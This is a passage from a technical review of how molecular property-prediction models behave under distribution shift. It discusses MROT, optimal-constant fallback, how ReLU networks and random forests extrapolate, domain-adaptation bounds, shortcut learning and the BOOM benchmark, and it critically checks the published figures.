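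In the covariate version, new scaffolds raised the RMSE of an ordinarily trained network from 4.78 to 5.80 on one set of reactions and from 9.49 to 22.90 on another. New mechanisms raised it from 29.13 to 118.44. Wang and colleagues conclude that mechanism shifts are much harder than structure shifts, partly because the errors are so much larger. The raw errors are hard to compare, though, because the sets contain different reactions and the error was already large on familiar mechanisms. The relative increase is a fairer comparison, and it was also larger for mechanisms, at a factor of 4.1 compared with 1.2 and 2.4 for scaffolds. None of eight methods designed for distribution shift consistently beat ordinary training.

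### How MROT matches old molecules to new ones

Those eight methods get no labels from the test distribution. Domain adaptation methods get some information about the new data. Wu and colleagues give MROT the structures of the new molecules without their labels for label-range shift, and a few labelled examples for the move from simulation to experiment. They observe that each shift usually comes with that kind of information, but it doesn't have to. A chemist could just as well have a few labels for molecules with extreme values, or only the structures for an unfamiliar category.

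The network has two parts. A feature extractor f turns a molecule into a list of numbers, its features, and a predictor h turns the features into a value for the property. Ordinary training adjusts both parts to fit the labelled molecules. MROT adds the goal of making the features of old and new molecules alike.

At each step, it takes a batch of b training molecules and b new ones and computes the distance D_ij between the features of training molecule i and new molecule j, for every pair. It then computes a transport plan T, a table of weights in which T_ij is the amount of molecule i matched to molecule j. Each row and each column must add up to 1/b, so every molecule in the batch is fully matched. Among all such plans, optimal transport picks the one with the lowest total cost:

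$$\min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} D_{ij}$$

Suppose the training molecules are A and B and the new ones are C and D. The distance is 1 from A to C, 4 from A to D, 3 from B to C and 2 from B to D. Matching A with C and B with D gives an average distance of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, while matching A with D and B with C gives (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, so the first matching is better.

MROT changes this basic problem in two ways. An entropy term spreads the weights over more pairs, which makes the plan faster to compute. A variance penalty, which Wu and colleagues introduced for numerical labels, discourages matching one new molecule to training molecules with very different labels. For new molecule j, the penalty is

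$$\Omega_j = \sum_i bT_{ij}\,(y_i - \bar{y}_j)^2, \qquad \bar{y}_j = \sum_i bT_{ij}\,y_i$$

If the plan matches a new molecule equally to training molecules with labels 2 and 10, the mean is 6 and the variance is 16. If the labels are 5 and 7, the mean is still 6 but the variance is 1. When the feature distances are similar, the plan will therefore favour the second match. Earlier work on classification used a similar rule that kept training examples of different classes from being matched to the same new example.

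With the plan held fixed, training then adjusts f so that the features of matched molecules move closer together, and the next batch begins.

A batch is a small sample and can give a distorted picture of the whole data set. To counter this, MROT sorts the molecules in each batch into clusters with similar features, and carries the centres of the clusters over to the next batch. It then forms triplets. Each has an anchor molecule a, a molecule p from the same cluster and a molecule n from another cluster. The triplet loss is

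$$\max\left(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \mu\right)$$

where d is the distance between two molecules and μ is a margin that grows with the distance between the clusters. If d(a,p) is 2 and d(a,n) is 5, the loss is 0 for a margin of 1, since n is already far enough away. For a margin of 4 the loss is 1, and training pushes n further out. The total loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary prediction loss, the transport cost and the triplet loss.

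### From low values to high ones

Wu and colleagues imitated a label-range shift by training on the 80% of molecules with the lowest values of a property and testing on the 10% with the highest. They used six collections of molecules and two networks, Molformer and EGNN, which both use the positions of atoms in space. The largest collection, QM9, has 133,885 small molecules with computed properties, including the HOMO energy, which is the energy of the highest orbital that holds electrons.

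The table gives some of the results. Errors for QM9 and QM7 are mean absolute errors (the average size of the difference between prediction and label), and the others are root mean square errors (RMSE). JDOT is an older method based on optimal transport.

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | JDOT | MROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, HOMO energy (eV) | Molformer | 0.502 | 0.439 | 0.405 |
| QM9, HOMO energy (eV) | EGNN | 0.600 | 0.498 | 0.472 |
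| QM7 | Molformer | 86.2 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| QM7 | EGNN | 58.6 | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | Molformer | 0.611 | 0.512 | 0.493 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | EGNN | 0.609 | 0.438 | 0.421 |
| Lipophilicity | Molformer | 1.249 | 1.121 | 1.104 |
| Lipophilicity | EGNN | 1.698 | 1.362 | 1.357 |

MROT had the lowest error in every comparison of this kind, and it lowered Molformer's error on the HOMO energy by 19%. JDOT achieved about two-thirds of that reduction. Several of MROT's improvements over JDOT are small compared with the variation between the three repeated runs. For example, Molformer's errors on the energy of the lowest empty orbital were 0.311 with JDOT and 0.307 with MROT, with standard deviations of about 0.035.

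The choice of network often mattered more than the choice of training method. On QM7, EGNN with ordinary training had a lower error than Molformer with MROT (58.6 against 82.6). On lipophilicity, Molformer with ordinary training did better than EGNN with MROT.

The evidence is mixed for Wu and colleagues' claim that MROT helps more on larger data sets. They say that larger sets need more batches and so suffer more from the distortion that the triplet loss corrects. With EGNN, however, MROT lowered the error by an average of 23% both for five QM9 properties and for the three smallest data sets. FreeSolv has only 643 molecules, so all of it could fit in one batch of 1,024, but MROT still lowered its error by 19% with one network and 31% with the other. This suggests that much of the benefit has another source.

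These results also don't show how much the shift reduced accuracy. Wu and colleagues' tables give errors for the new molecules but not for held-out molecules within the old range. An error of 0.502 eV could be ten times the usual error for such a network or only slightly above it.

The experiment is also easier than real use because the unlabelled molecules that MROT receives all come from the top tenth, and selecting them required knowing their labels. A chemist searching for molecules with extreme values would have a mixed list of candidates, most of which would probably have ordinary values.

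### Can matched features give values outside the old range?

Matching features is risky when the label ranges differ. Suppose training gives the features of the new molecules exactly the same distribution as those of the training molecules. The predictor h depends only on the features, so its predictions also have the same distribution for both groups. If h is accurate on the training molecules, its predictions for the new ones will stay within the training molecules' label range.

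For example, suppose the training labels are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and the new labels evenly from 9 to 10. With perfect matching and a perfect fit to the training data, the predictions for the new molecules average 4 while the true values average 9.5, so the average error is 5.5. A model that predicted 8 for every new molecule would have an average error of 1.5.

The variance penalty doesn't remove this problem. It favours matches whose training labels are close to one another, but the average of those labels can never exceed the highest training label. For example, a new molecule with a true value of 12 could be matched to training molecules with labels 5 and 7, with a penalty of only 1. Requiring every molecule in the batch to be matched adds to the difficulty, because even the training molecules with the lowest values must be matched to something in the top tenth.

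In the experiments, however, matching features lowered the error. Even DANN, which trains f so that a second network cannot distinguish old molecules from new ones, reduced Molformer's error on the HOMO energy from 0.502 to 0.440 eV. In the kinetics benchmark, DANN had reduced the error on new mechanisms only from 118.44 to 116.41, well within the variation between runs.

Incomplete matching is one likely reason the predicted harm did not appear. The transport cost is only one term in the loss, and the triplet loss counteracts it by pushing clusters apart. In Wu and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the features for QM8, another of the six collections, molecules with high values lie apart from those with low values after training with MROT. If the features had matched completely, the two groups would overlap. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, so this is weak evidence on its own.

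Their test of MROT's separate parts supports the same conclusion. In this test, Molformer's error on FreeSolv was 0.614 with ordinary training, 0.579 with transport alone and 0.547 with the triplet loss alone. The triplet loss alone also did slightly better than transport alone on three of the other four collections tested. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require matching old molecules to new ones. Adding the variance penalty to transport improved results on all five collections, by about 1% on two and by 22% on QM8.

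This doesn't show that MROT can predict values above the range of the training labels. The average error would also fall if predictions that had been far too low rose to just below the highest training label. Distinguishing the two cases would require comparing individual predictions with that label.

### From simulated to measured frameworks

A few labels from the new data reduce the risk more directly, because the ordinary prediction loss then penalises predictions that stay in the wrong range. Wu and colleagues tested this on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. They adapted a model from CoRE-MOF, which has 10,066 frameworks with simulated properties, to Exp-MOF, which has 113 with experimental values. In one version, a quarter of the experimental frameworks (about 28) had labels during training, and in the other, half did.

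When both datasets have labels, the transport plan can use a distance that includes them. The simplest choice adds the distance between two frameworks' features to the distance between their labels, after rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1. But this gives the same total to a pair with distances of 0.5 and 0.5 as to a pair with very different features (0.9) and similar labels (0.1). Wu and colleagues add a term that is zero when the two distances are equal and grows as they diverge. If both distances count equally and the new term has a weight of 0.2, which worked best, the first pair's total stays at 1.0 and the second's rises to about 1.44.

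The RMSE on the experimental frameworks was:

| Network | Share with labels | Ordinary training | MLDG | MROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molformer | 25% | 33.283 | 31.403 | 28.354 |
| Molformer | 50% | 32.611 | 19.666 | 27.590 |
| EGNN | 25% | 28.363 | 26.303 | 25.607 |
| EGNN | 50% | 29.045 | 27.033 | 25.030 |

MLDG is a meta-learning method that simulates shifts during training. Its value of 19.666 would make it by far the best method in that row, yet the published table marks it as second best and MROT as best. The most obvious explanation is that 19.666 is a misprint for 29.666, which would be second best and fit the other MLDG results.

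The number may also be left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which MROT's error with half the labels was 19.42 instead of 27.59, so 19.666 could have been second best. Either way, the entry is not good evidence that MLDG beat MROT.

The difference between the two versions is a reason for caution. The same method, on a data set with the same name and the same share of labels, had an error of 19.42 in one version and 27.59 in the other. With so few experimental frameworks, changing which ones are in the test set could change the error a great deal. The published table also gives no standard deviations for this experiment. With EGNN, ordinary training had a slightly higher error with twice as many labels (29.045 against 28.363), and that difference of about 0.7 is as large as MROT's lead over MLDG with a quarter of the labels.

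The benefit of the extra distance term also depends on its weight. With a quarter of the labels, the simple sum gave an RMSE of 29.581. Adding the term lowered this to 28.354 at a weight of 0.2, but raised it to 30.410 at a weight of 1 and 39.453 at a weight of 100.

Even the best predictions were rough. The highest correlation between predicted and experimental values was 0.545, for EGNN with MROT and half the labels. Even with a straight-line correction, those predictions would leave about 70% of the variance in the experimental values unexplained. The experiment doesn't show how much of that comes from differences between simulation and measurement, and how much from frameworks that would be hard to predict anyway.

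## Rotated and redrawn images: what a network predicts on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network returns a prediction for any input of the right format, even one that looks nothing like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions for such inputs often move towards one constant value, which can be worked out from the training labels alone.

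### The best constant prediction

Suppose a model had to give the same answer for every input. Its best answer would be the one with the lowest average loss over the training labels:

$$f^*_{constant} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i)$$

Kang and colleagues use the term "optimal constant solution" for the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when used for every input. For squared error, it is the mean training label, so the labels 2, 3 and 10 give 5. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training set. If 10% of the training compounds are active and 90% are inactive, it gives every compound a 10% chance of being active. If a network predicts both a mean and a spread for each input, the optimal constant solution is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

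In a first demonstration, networks trained on upright handwritten digits and on clean photographs were tested on rotated pictures of the digit 6 and noisy pictures of cars. As the rotation or noise increased, the average prediction moved closer to the best constant prediction. In the networks that predict a spread, the predicted spread grew, so the effect was not just outputs shrinking towards zero.

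### Eight data sets

The main experiments used eight data sets. All the changes were non-semantic shifts:

| Training data | Changed test data | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | the same classes with noise, blur and similar damage | form |
| ImageNet photographs (200 classes) | artistic renditions; sketches | form |
| OfficeHome product pictures | photographs, clip art and art | form |
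| UTKFace portraits, labelled by age | blurred portraits | form |
| BREEDS Living-17 and Non-living-26 (two sets) | the same classes, but new subclasses | category |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users | category |
| Skin images | images of patients from other countries | category, perhaps also form |

Kang and colleagues measured how far the test data had shifted from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. For each test example, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from the test set, and the average of these probabilities is the score. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the best constant prediction, for both images and text and across three loss functions.

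A high score does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. If the training set contains every breed of dog and the test set only spaniels, the score will be high, but a network that recognises dogs may be as accurate as before. The Amazon results also need caution, because the team strengthened the shift by keeping only test reviews that had been misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

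Kang and colleagues also note that the distance to the constant can be compared only between test sets with roughly the same labels. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about changes of form and category, but not about shifts in the range of labels.

### Why the biases take over

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input φ by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of numbers b, called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, which gives σ(Wφ + b). The biases are the same for every input. If Wφ is small, they largely determine the output.

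For example, suppose the biases alone would produce a prediction of 4, and familiar inputs add a signal between −4 and 4. Predictions for familiar inputs then range from 0 to 8. If unfamiliar inputs produce signals only a tenth as large, their predictions range from 3.6 to 4.4.

Kang and colleagues found this pattern inside networks trained on digits and small photographs. In the later layers, Wφ shrank as the team increased the rotation or noise. A layer's weights respond strongly to only a few input directions. Training examples lay mostly along those directions, and unfamiliar examples less so. When the team set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and renditions.

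It is less clear why the biases should encode the best constant. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives one possible reason, having found that bias terms drive networks to learn the average output early in training. Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified classifier with labels of −1 and 1 and a single bias, and proved that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training points nearest the boundary between the classes. The bias matches the best constant only if those points have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

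### Where the pattern failed

Adversarial pictures, which are altered slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error, were an exception. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits in this way, the network's predictions were further from the constant than they were for ordinary digits. The internal signals were also larger, perhaps because the alterations push a picture towards the directions to which the weights respond.

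Another exception was a network that predicts age from portraits. Blur moved its predictions closer to the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it, toward older ages. The team suspects that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A very unfamiliar input can therefore still produce a strong signal if it contains a feature the network uses.

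### Choosing a safer constant

The constant a network falls back to depends on the loss, so a designer can sometimes choose a loss that makes the constant safe. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The reward for declining is always 0, so a network that falls back to these constants declines. On four data sets, the network declined more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier that also had the option almost never declined.

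A network trained with squared error to predict a property has no such protection, because its constant is the mean training label, which looks like any other prediction. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting the mean can be more dangerous than a prediction that grows without limit, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middle value.

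### Networks that continue in a straight line

Some networks do keep growing. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied plain networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They took a direction v from the origin and followed the prediction f outwards along it. Far from the training data, each further step of length h changes the prediction by an almost constant amount:

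$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

Extrapolating in a straight line is only accurate if the true relation is also straight. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Near x = 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. With the sigmoid function, which levels off in both directions, the predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a function often used in transformers, a small network's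 predictions grew on both sides, but at x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

ReLU networks can be accurate far outside the training range if the true relation consists of straight pieces and the training data include every corner. Rocha and colleagues give the example of y = |x|, which has a single corner at 0.

Even for a linear relation, the training data must vary in every direction. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input was constant in training or always had the same sign. For instance, if no training molecule contains fluorine, the data do not determine how much each fluorine atom should add to the prediction. A category shift can therefore be harmful even when the rule is simple.

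A graph network can predict better on unfamiliar graphs if its design leaves only linear relations to learn. Xu and colleagues tested this on finding the shortest path through a graph. The standard procedure adds the length of each link to a distance already found and keeps the smallest total. A network with a built-in "take the smallest" step only has to learn the addition, and it worked well on graphs unlike those in training, while a network that summed over neighbours did not.

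### Which networks do which

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. A classifier's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot grow without limit. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within bounds. Rocha and colleagues therefore expect unlimited growth in networks that predict an unbounded number, have no normalisation and take only a few inputs. Networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of a picture, are more likely to fall back to a constant prediction.

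Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a fallback does not require bounded outputs or normalisation. Their networks for age and skin images could predict any number, and internal signals also shrank in networks without normalisation.

How the input changes probably also matters. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value exactly doubles the output. Xu and colleagues made inputs increasingly large in a fixed direction, so the output could keep growing. Rotating or blurring a picture changes its pattern but keeps the pixel values within their usual range, and the new pattern may activate few of the features the network uses. The same network's output could therefore grow under one change and fall back under another. A much larger molecule may make the output grow if the network adds up contributions from each atom, as with the excited-state model X-MACE, while an unfamiliar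 chemical group may produce only a weak signal.

### The ceiling on random forests

A random forest can never predict a value above its highest training label. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts the training examples into groups by asking questions about their inputs. For a new example, a tree finds the matching group and returns the average label there. The forest then averages the trees' answers. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the result as

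$$\hat{Y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,Y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x) = 1$$

A weighted average of this kind must lie between the lowest and highest Y_i, for any new input and any number of trees.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of corn yields in Iowa, which have generally risen over the years. A random forest trained on past harvests cannot predict a yield higher than any in its training data, even when the trend suggests one. For 2015, its RMSE was slightly more than 10% higher than that of an ordinary linear regression. Unusually hot and dry years also had weather outside the training range, so this limit on its predictions may explain only part of the gap.

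On inputs outside the training range, a forest can keep predicting a value at the edge of its usual range rather than falling back to the average label. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a forest to predict the radii of planets and increased the mass of the host star beyond the training range. The forest predicted a radius at the edge of the range it had already been predicting. Boosted trees, which add up successive corrections instead of averaging, can predict slightly above the highest training label, but their predictions also become constant once an input passes the last threshold the trees use for it.

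A simple remedy is to fit a linear regression first, train the forest on its errors, and add the two predictions. The linear part lets the prediction exceed the highest training label. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, this did far better than an ordinary forest when one input moved mostly outside its usual range. The method relies on the linear trend continuing, so it has the same weakness as a ReLU network.

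### The same fallback under two shifts

A model that falls back to the mean training label usually makes larger errors when the new labels lie outside the training range. Suppose the training labels are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and the model predicts their mean, 4, for every unfamiliar input. Its mean squared error is then the squared distance between 4 and the mean of the new labels, plus the variance of the new labels.

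| New data | Mean label | Variance | RMSE of always predicting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| new category, labels from 0 to 8 | 4 | 5.33 | √(0 + 5.33) = 2.3 |
| labels from 8 to 10 | 9 | 0.33 | √(25 + 0.33) = 5.0 |

The model has lost all information about the input in both cases, but the error is more than twice as large under label-range shift. If the predictions moved only halfway from the true values to 4, both errors would halve and their ratio would stay the same.

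R² would greatly exaggerate the difference. It is 0 for the new category and −75 for the labels from 8 to 10, partly because those labels vary little.

In this example, every label above 8 is further from the mean than any label inside the range. That may not be true when the training labels are lopsided. If most are near 0 and the mean is 1, predicting the mean gives an error of about 1 for a new label just below 0, but an error of 6 for a label of 7, which is well inside the range.

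The two kinds of model can also rank differently under the two shifts. A forest that predicts 8, its maximum, would have an RMSE of only 1.2 on the labels from 8 to 10. If it also predicted 8 for a new category with labels from 0 to 8, its RMSE would be 4.6, twice that of always predicting 4.

The calculation shows how much a full fallback would reduce accuracy, but not how often one happens. Models of crystals provide more direct evidence about label-range shift, since their predictions often stay near the range of the training labels.

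### What the Ben-David bound promises

The best-known theoretical limit on error under shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two classes. Let S be the source domain, where the training data come from, and T the target domain, where the classifier is used. For every classifier h in a chosen family H,

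$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

with a further allowance for sampling error when the data are finite. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the two domains. The divergence d measures how differently the inputs are distributed. To find it, one compares how often two classifiers from the family disagree in S and in T, and ½d is the largest difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the best joint error: the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

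To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In the target domain, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate differs from the source domain's by at most ½d. In the source domain, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

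If the source error is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 17%. If λ is 50% instead, the limit rises to 65%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin. A λ of 50% also means that no classifier in the family has a joint error below 50%, so one with a source error of 5% must have a target error of at least 45%.

Researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, for example by training a classifier to tell the domains apart, much as Kang and colleagues did for their score. But calculating λ requires labels from the target domain, as *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out, and these are usually missing. The bound is also of little use when the domains are easy to separate. If the family is flexible enough to separate them perfectly, ½d can reach 1, and any error rate is then consistent with the bound.

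Matching the features of old and new data, as MROT does for molecules, lowers the divergence but can raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0.

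Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But class 1 is the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so any answer that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. The best joint error therefore rises from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

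### Features that hold only in the training domain

Even when λ is low, training may not find the classifier that works in both domains, because another feature may predict the label just as well in the training data and fail elsewhere.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate on images from sources included in training but did poorly on images from other sources. The team's explanation is that a network can use differences between X-ray machines, or in how patients are positioned, instead of signs of disease.

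Suppose the two classes are equally common, and one machine took 90% of the COVID-19 images and 10% of the others. A classifier that recognises only the machine is right 90% of the time. At a new hospital with a single machine, it gives every patient the same answer and is right half the time.

Chemical data contain similar shortcuts. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a model to guess which of 1,815 authors had published a molecule, using only its structure. The right author was among its first five guesses 60% of the time, even for new scaffolds. They then used the guessed authors and a protein's identity to predict whether the molecule is active against that protein. This gave an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that used the structure directly.

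The author guesses come from the structure and preserve much of it, so they may also carry real chemical information. The result therefore does not prove that the structure-based model relies on authorship. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing on molecules from authors absent from training, which would show whether accuracy depends on the shortcut.

The choice of score also matters. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) tested models that predicted whether a perovskite solar cell was among the most efficient 10%. Answering "no" for every cell would be right about 90% of the time. A model that used only guessed authors, journals and years was right 90.0% of the time, and one that used the composition was right 89.9%, so these figures are weak evidence that either model had learned anything useful. For battery capacity, a model that used the guessed publication details did no better than always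 predicting the mean.

Removing every feature that does not cause the label can make a model less accurate in new environments. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several environments that differ in a hidden cause. The label rose with the input within each environment, but fell with it in a regression on the pooled data. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved predictions in new environments. A feature such as the measuring instrument can therefore be a misleading shortcut in one data set but improve predictions in another.

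## Molecules with property values beyond the training range

Chemists often look for molecules with more extreme properties than any they know, so a model that guides the search has to predict values beyond its training range. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 15 models do this for ten properties.

Eight of the ten properties come from QM9, the collection of small molecules also used in MROT's low-to-high test. They include the HOMO energy, the heat capacity and the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. The other two are the density and the heat of formation of the solid, for 10,206 molecules that chemists have synthesized. The labels for all ten were calculated with DFT.

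### How BOOM picks the extreme molecules

Antoniuk and colleagues estimate how common each label value is. They place a small bell curve K of width b on every label in the data set and add up the curves:

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{y - y_i}{b}\right)$$

They hold out the 10% of QM9 molecules with the lowest values of p̂, and the 1,000 molecules with the lowest values in the other collection. A random sample of the remaining molecules serves as an ordinary test set, and the error on it is the in-range error. The out-of-range error is the error on the held-out molecules with rare values.

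When the label distribution has a single peak, the rare values lie at its two ends, so the test covers unusually low and unusually high labels. Unlike a plain range, the density estimate also counts a single absurd label as rare, along with values in a wide gap between two groups of labels. Values in such a gap are not strictly a label-range shift.

Two of the models, a random forest and a small neural network, use a fixed list of chemical descriptors. Four are transformers that take a molecule as a line of text. Chemprop and TGNN are graph networks that use only atoms and bonds, and the other seven models also use the positions of atoms in space or the distances between them.

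### Three times the error, on average

No model did well on every property. GotenNet, a graph network that uses distances, had the lowest out-of-range RMSE on seven of the ten. Its out-of-range error was on average three times its in-range error, but the ratio ranged from 1.2 for the zero-point vibrational energy (the vibrational energy that remains at absolute zero) to 6.8 for the dipole moment.

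| Property | Model | In-range RMSE | Out-of-range RMSE | Ratio | R² within the tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of formation (kcal/mol) | GotenNet | 5.44 | 15.54 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| | random forest | 24.43 | 139.89 | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| Density (g/cm³) | GotenNet | 0.0070 | 0.0360 | 5.1 | 0.95 |
| | random forest | 0.0248 | 0.1815 | 7.3 | 0.02 |
| HOMO energy (hartree) | GotenNet | 0.0052 | 0.0126 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
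| | random forest | 0.0061 | 0.0304 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| Heat capacity (cal/mol·K) | GotenNet | 0.197 | 0.302 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| | random forest | 0.375 | 3.362 | 9.0 | 0.01 |

Across all the models and properties, Antoniuk and colleagues found that poor accuracy inside the training range usually went with poor accuracy outside it, but good accuracy inside the range did not reliably predict good accuracy outside it. For example, the random forest was almost as accurate as GotenNet on ordinary HOMO energies, but its error on extreme ones was more than twice GotenNet's.

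All 15 models did badly on the extremes of four properties: the dipole moment, the HOMO energy, the energy of the lowest empty orbital (LUMO) and the gap between those two energies. These properties depend on how electrons are arranged across the whole molecule, and Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models fail because their inputs contain no explicit information about electrons. Heat capacity is easier to predict, probably because, like polar surface area, it is roughly a sum of contributions from a molecule's parts. TGNN and Chemprop both take only atoms and bonds as input, but TGNN's R² within the tails of heat capacity was 0.93 and Chemprop's was 0.46, so the input alone does not determine accuracy.

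### Why each tail has its own R²

R² can be misleadingly high when the test molecules come from both ends of the distribution. Suppose the training labels run from 2 to 8, and the held-out labels are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10. A model predicts about 2.5 for every molecule in the lower tail and about 7.5 for every molecule in the upper tail. These predictions don't distinguish between molecules within a tail, but R² over all the held-out molecules is still 0.84 because the tails are far apart. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore compute R² within each tail and average the two results.

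The benchmark's R² also seems to differ from the usual one, which is 1 minus the ratio of mean squared error to label variance. One model has an out-of-range RMSE of 69,968 for polarizability (how easily an electric field displaces a molecule's electrons) and an R² of 0.06, but the usual formula would give an enormous negative number. The scores must be squared correlations, which lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the predictions follow a straight line when plotted against the labels. A model that predicts every label one unit too low has a squared correlation of 1. GotenNet's 0.95 for density is therefore good evidence that it can rank very dense molecules, but the RMSE is needed to judge how accurate its predicted densities are.

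*S1-Omni* (2026), which presents one large model for text, spectra, molecules and proteins, overlooks this difference. On BOOM's splits, the model had a lower RMSE than GotenNet for the HOMO energy, the LUMO energy and the gap, but its R² within the tails was −1.53, −1.91 and −3.04. The paper compares these values with GotenNet's 0.15, 0.33 and 0.03 and concludes that its model fails to rank the extreme molecules correctly. Squared correlations cannot be negative, so the two sets of values must come from different formulas. A negative R² under the usual formula doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, either. If the labels were spread evenly between 8 and 10 and a model predicted each one unit too low, the ranking would be perfect and R² would be −2.

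The paper's plots are better evidence, and show the model overestimating low values and underestimating high ones. Antoniuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in most models that did badly, where a plot of predicted against true values had an S shape, flat at both ends. These models grouped extreme molecules together, but their predictions stayed near the edge of the training range, so they were not simply predicting a single constant.

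### Misplaced decimal points

The RMSE of 69,968 is for the Regression Transformer, which generates its prediction as text, one digit at a time. In an example from Antoniuk and colleagues, the true value was 0.913 and the model generated "00913". The digits are right, but the missing decimal point makes the number 1,000 times too large.

RMSE squares each error, so a few such outputs can determine the whole score. If one prediction among 10,000 is 913 instead of 0.913 and all the others are perfect, the RMSE is 9.1. Such outputs also make the score very unstable. For this model on heat capacity, Antoniuk and colleagues reported an out-of-range RMSE of 5.9 in the benchmark's first version and 11,435 in the final version. For the gap, where the model apparently wrote no such numbers, its error of 0.0339 was similar to the random forest's 0.0371. The huge errors are therefore a failure of number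 formatting and are weak evidence of what the model learned about chemistry.

A few published entries show a lower error out of range than in range, and none is good evidence that extreme molecules are easier:

- In the first version, TGNN's error fell from 0.0157 in range to 0.0145 out of range for density, and from 0.0372 to 0.0129 for the gap. Its in-range error for the gap was six times Chemprop's, so training had probably gone wrong. The final version averages three runs, and both comparisons are reversed (0.0258 to 0.0331, and 0.0178 to 0.0424).
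- A summary table in the final version gives out-of-range errors for polarizability of 0.3089 and 0.4772, both below the in-range errors beside them. The first version has 3.0890 and 4.7729 for the same models, so these are misplaced decimal points too, this time by people.
- Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model that received no training on these data sets, had errors for heat capacity of 57.8 in range and 32.0 out of range. Heat capacities in QM9 are all below 50, so answering zero every time would have given a lower in-range error. "In range" also means little for a model that never saw the training set.

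In the final version, Graphormer's out-of-range errors are identical to those of MoLFormer, a transformer that takes text as input, for nine of the ten properties. One row was almost certainly copied into the other by mistake, so the table provides no evidence about Graphormer.

### What more training did

Before training on the property labels, three of the transformers learned to fill in missing parts of the text notation for large collections of molecules. This pretraining lowered their in-range error by 12% to 35% but barely changed the average out-of-range error.

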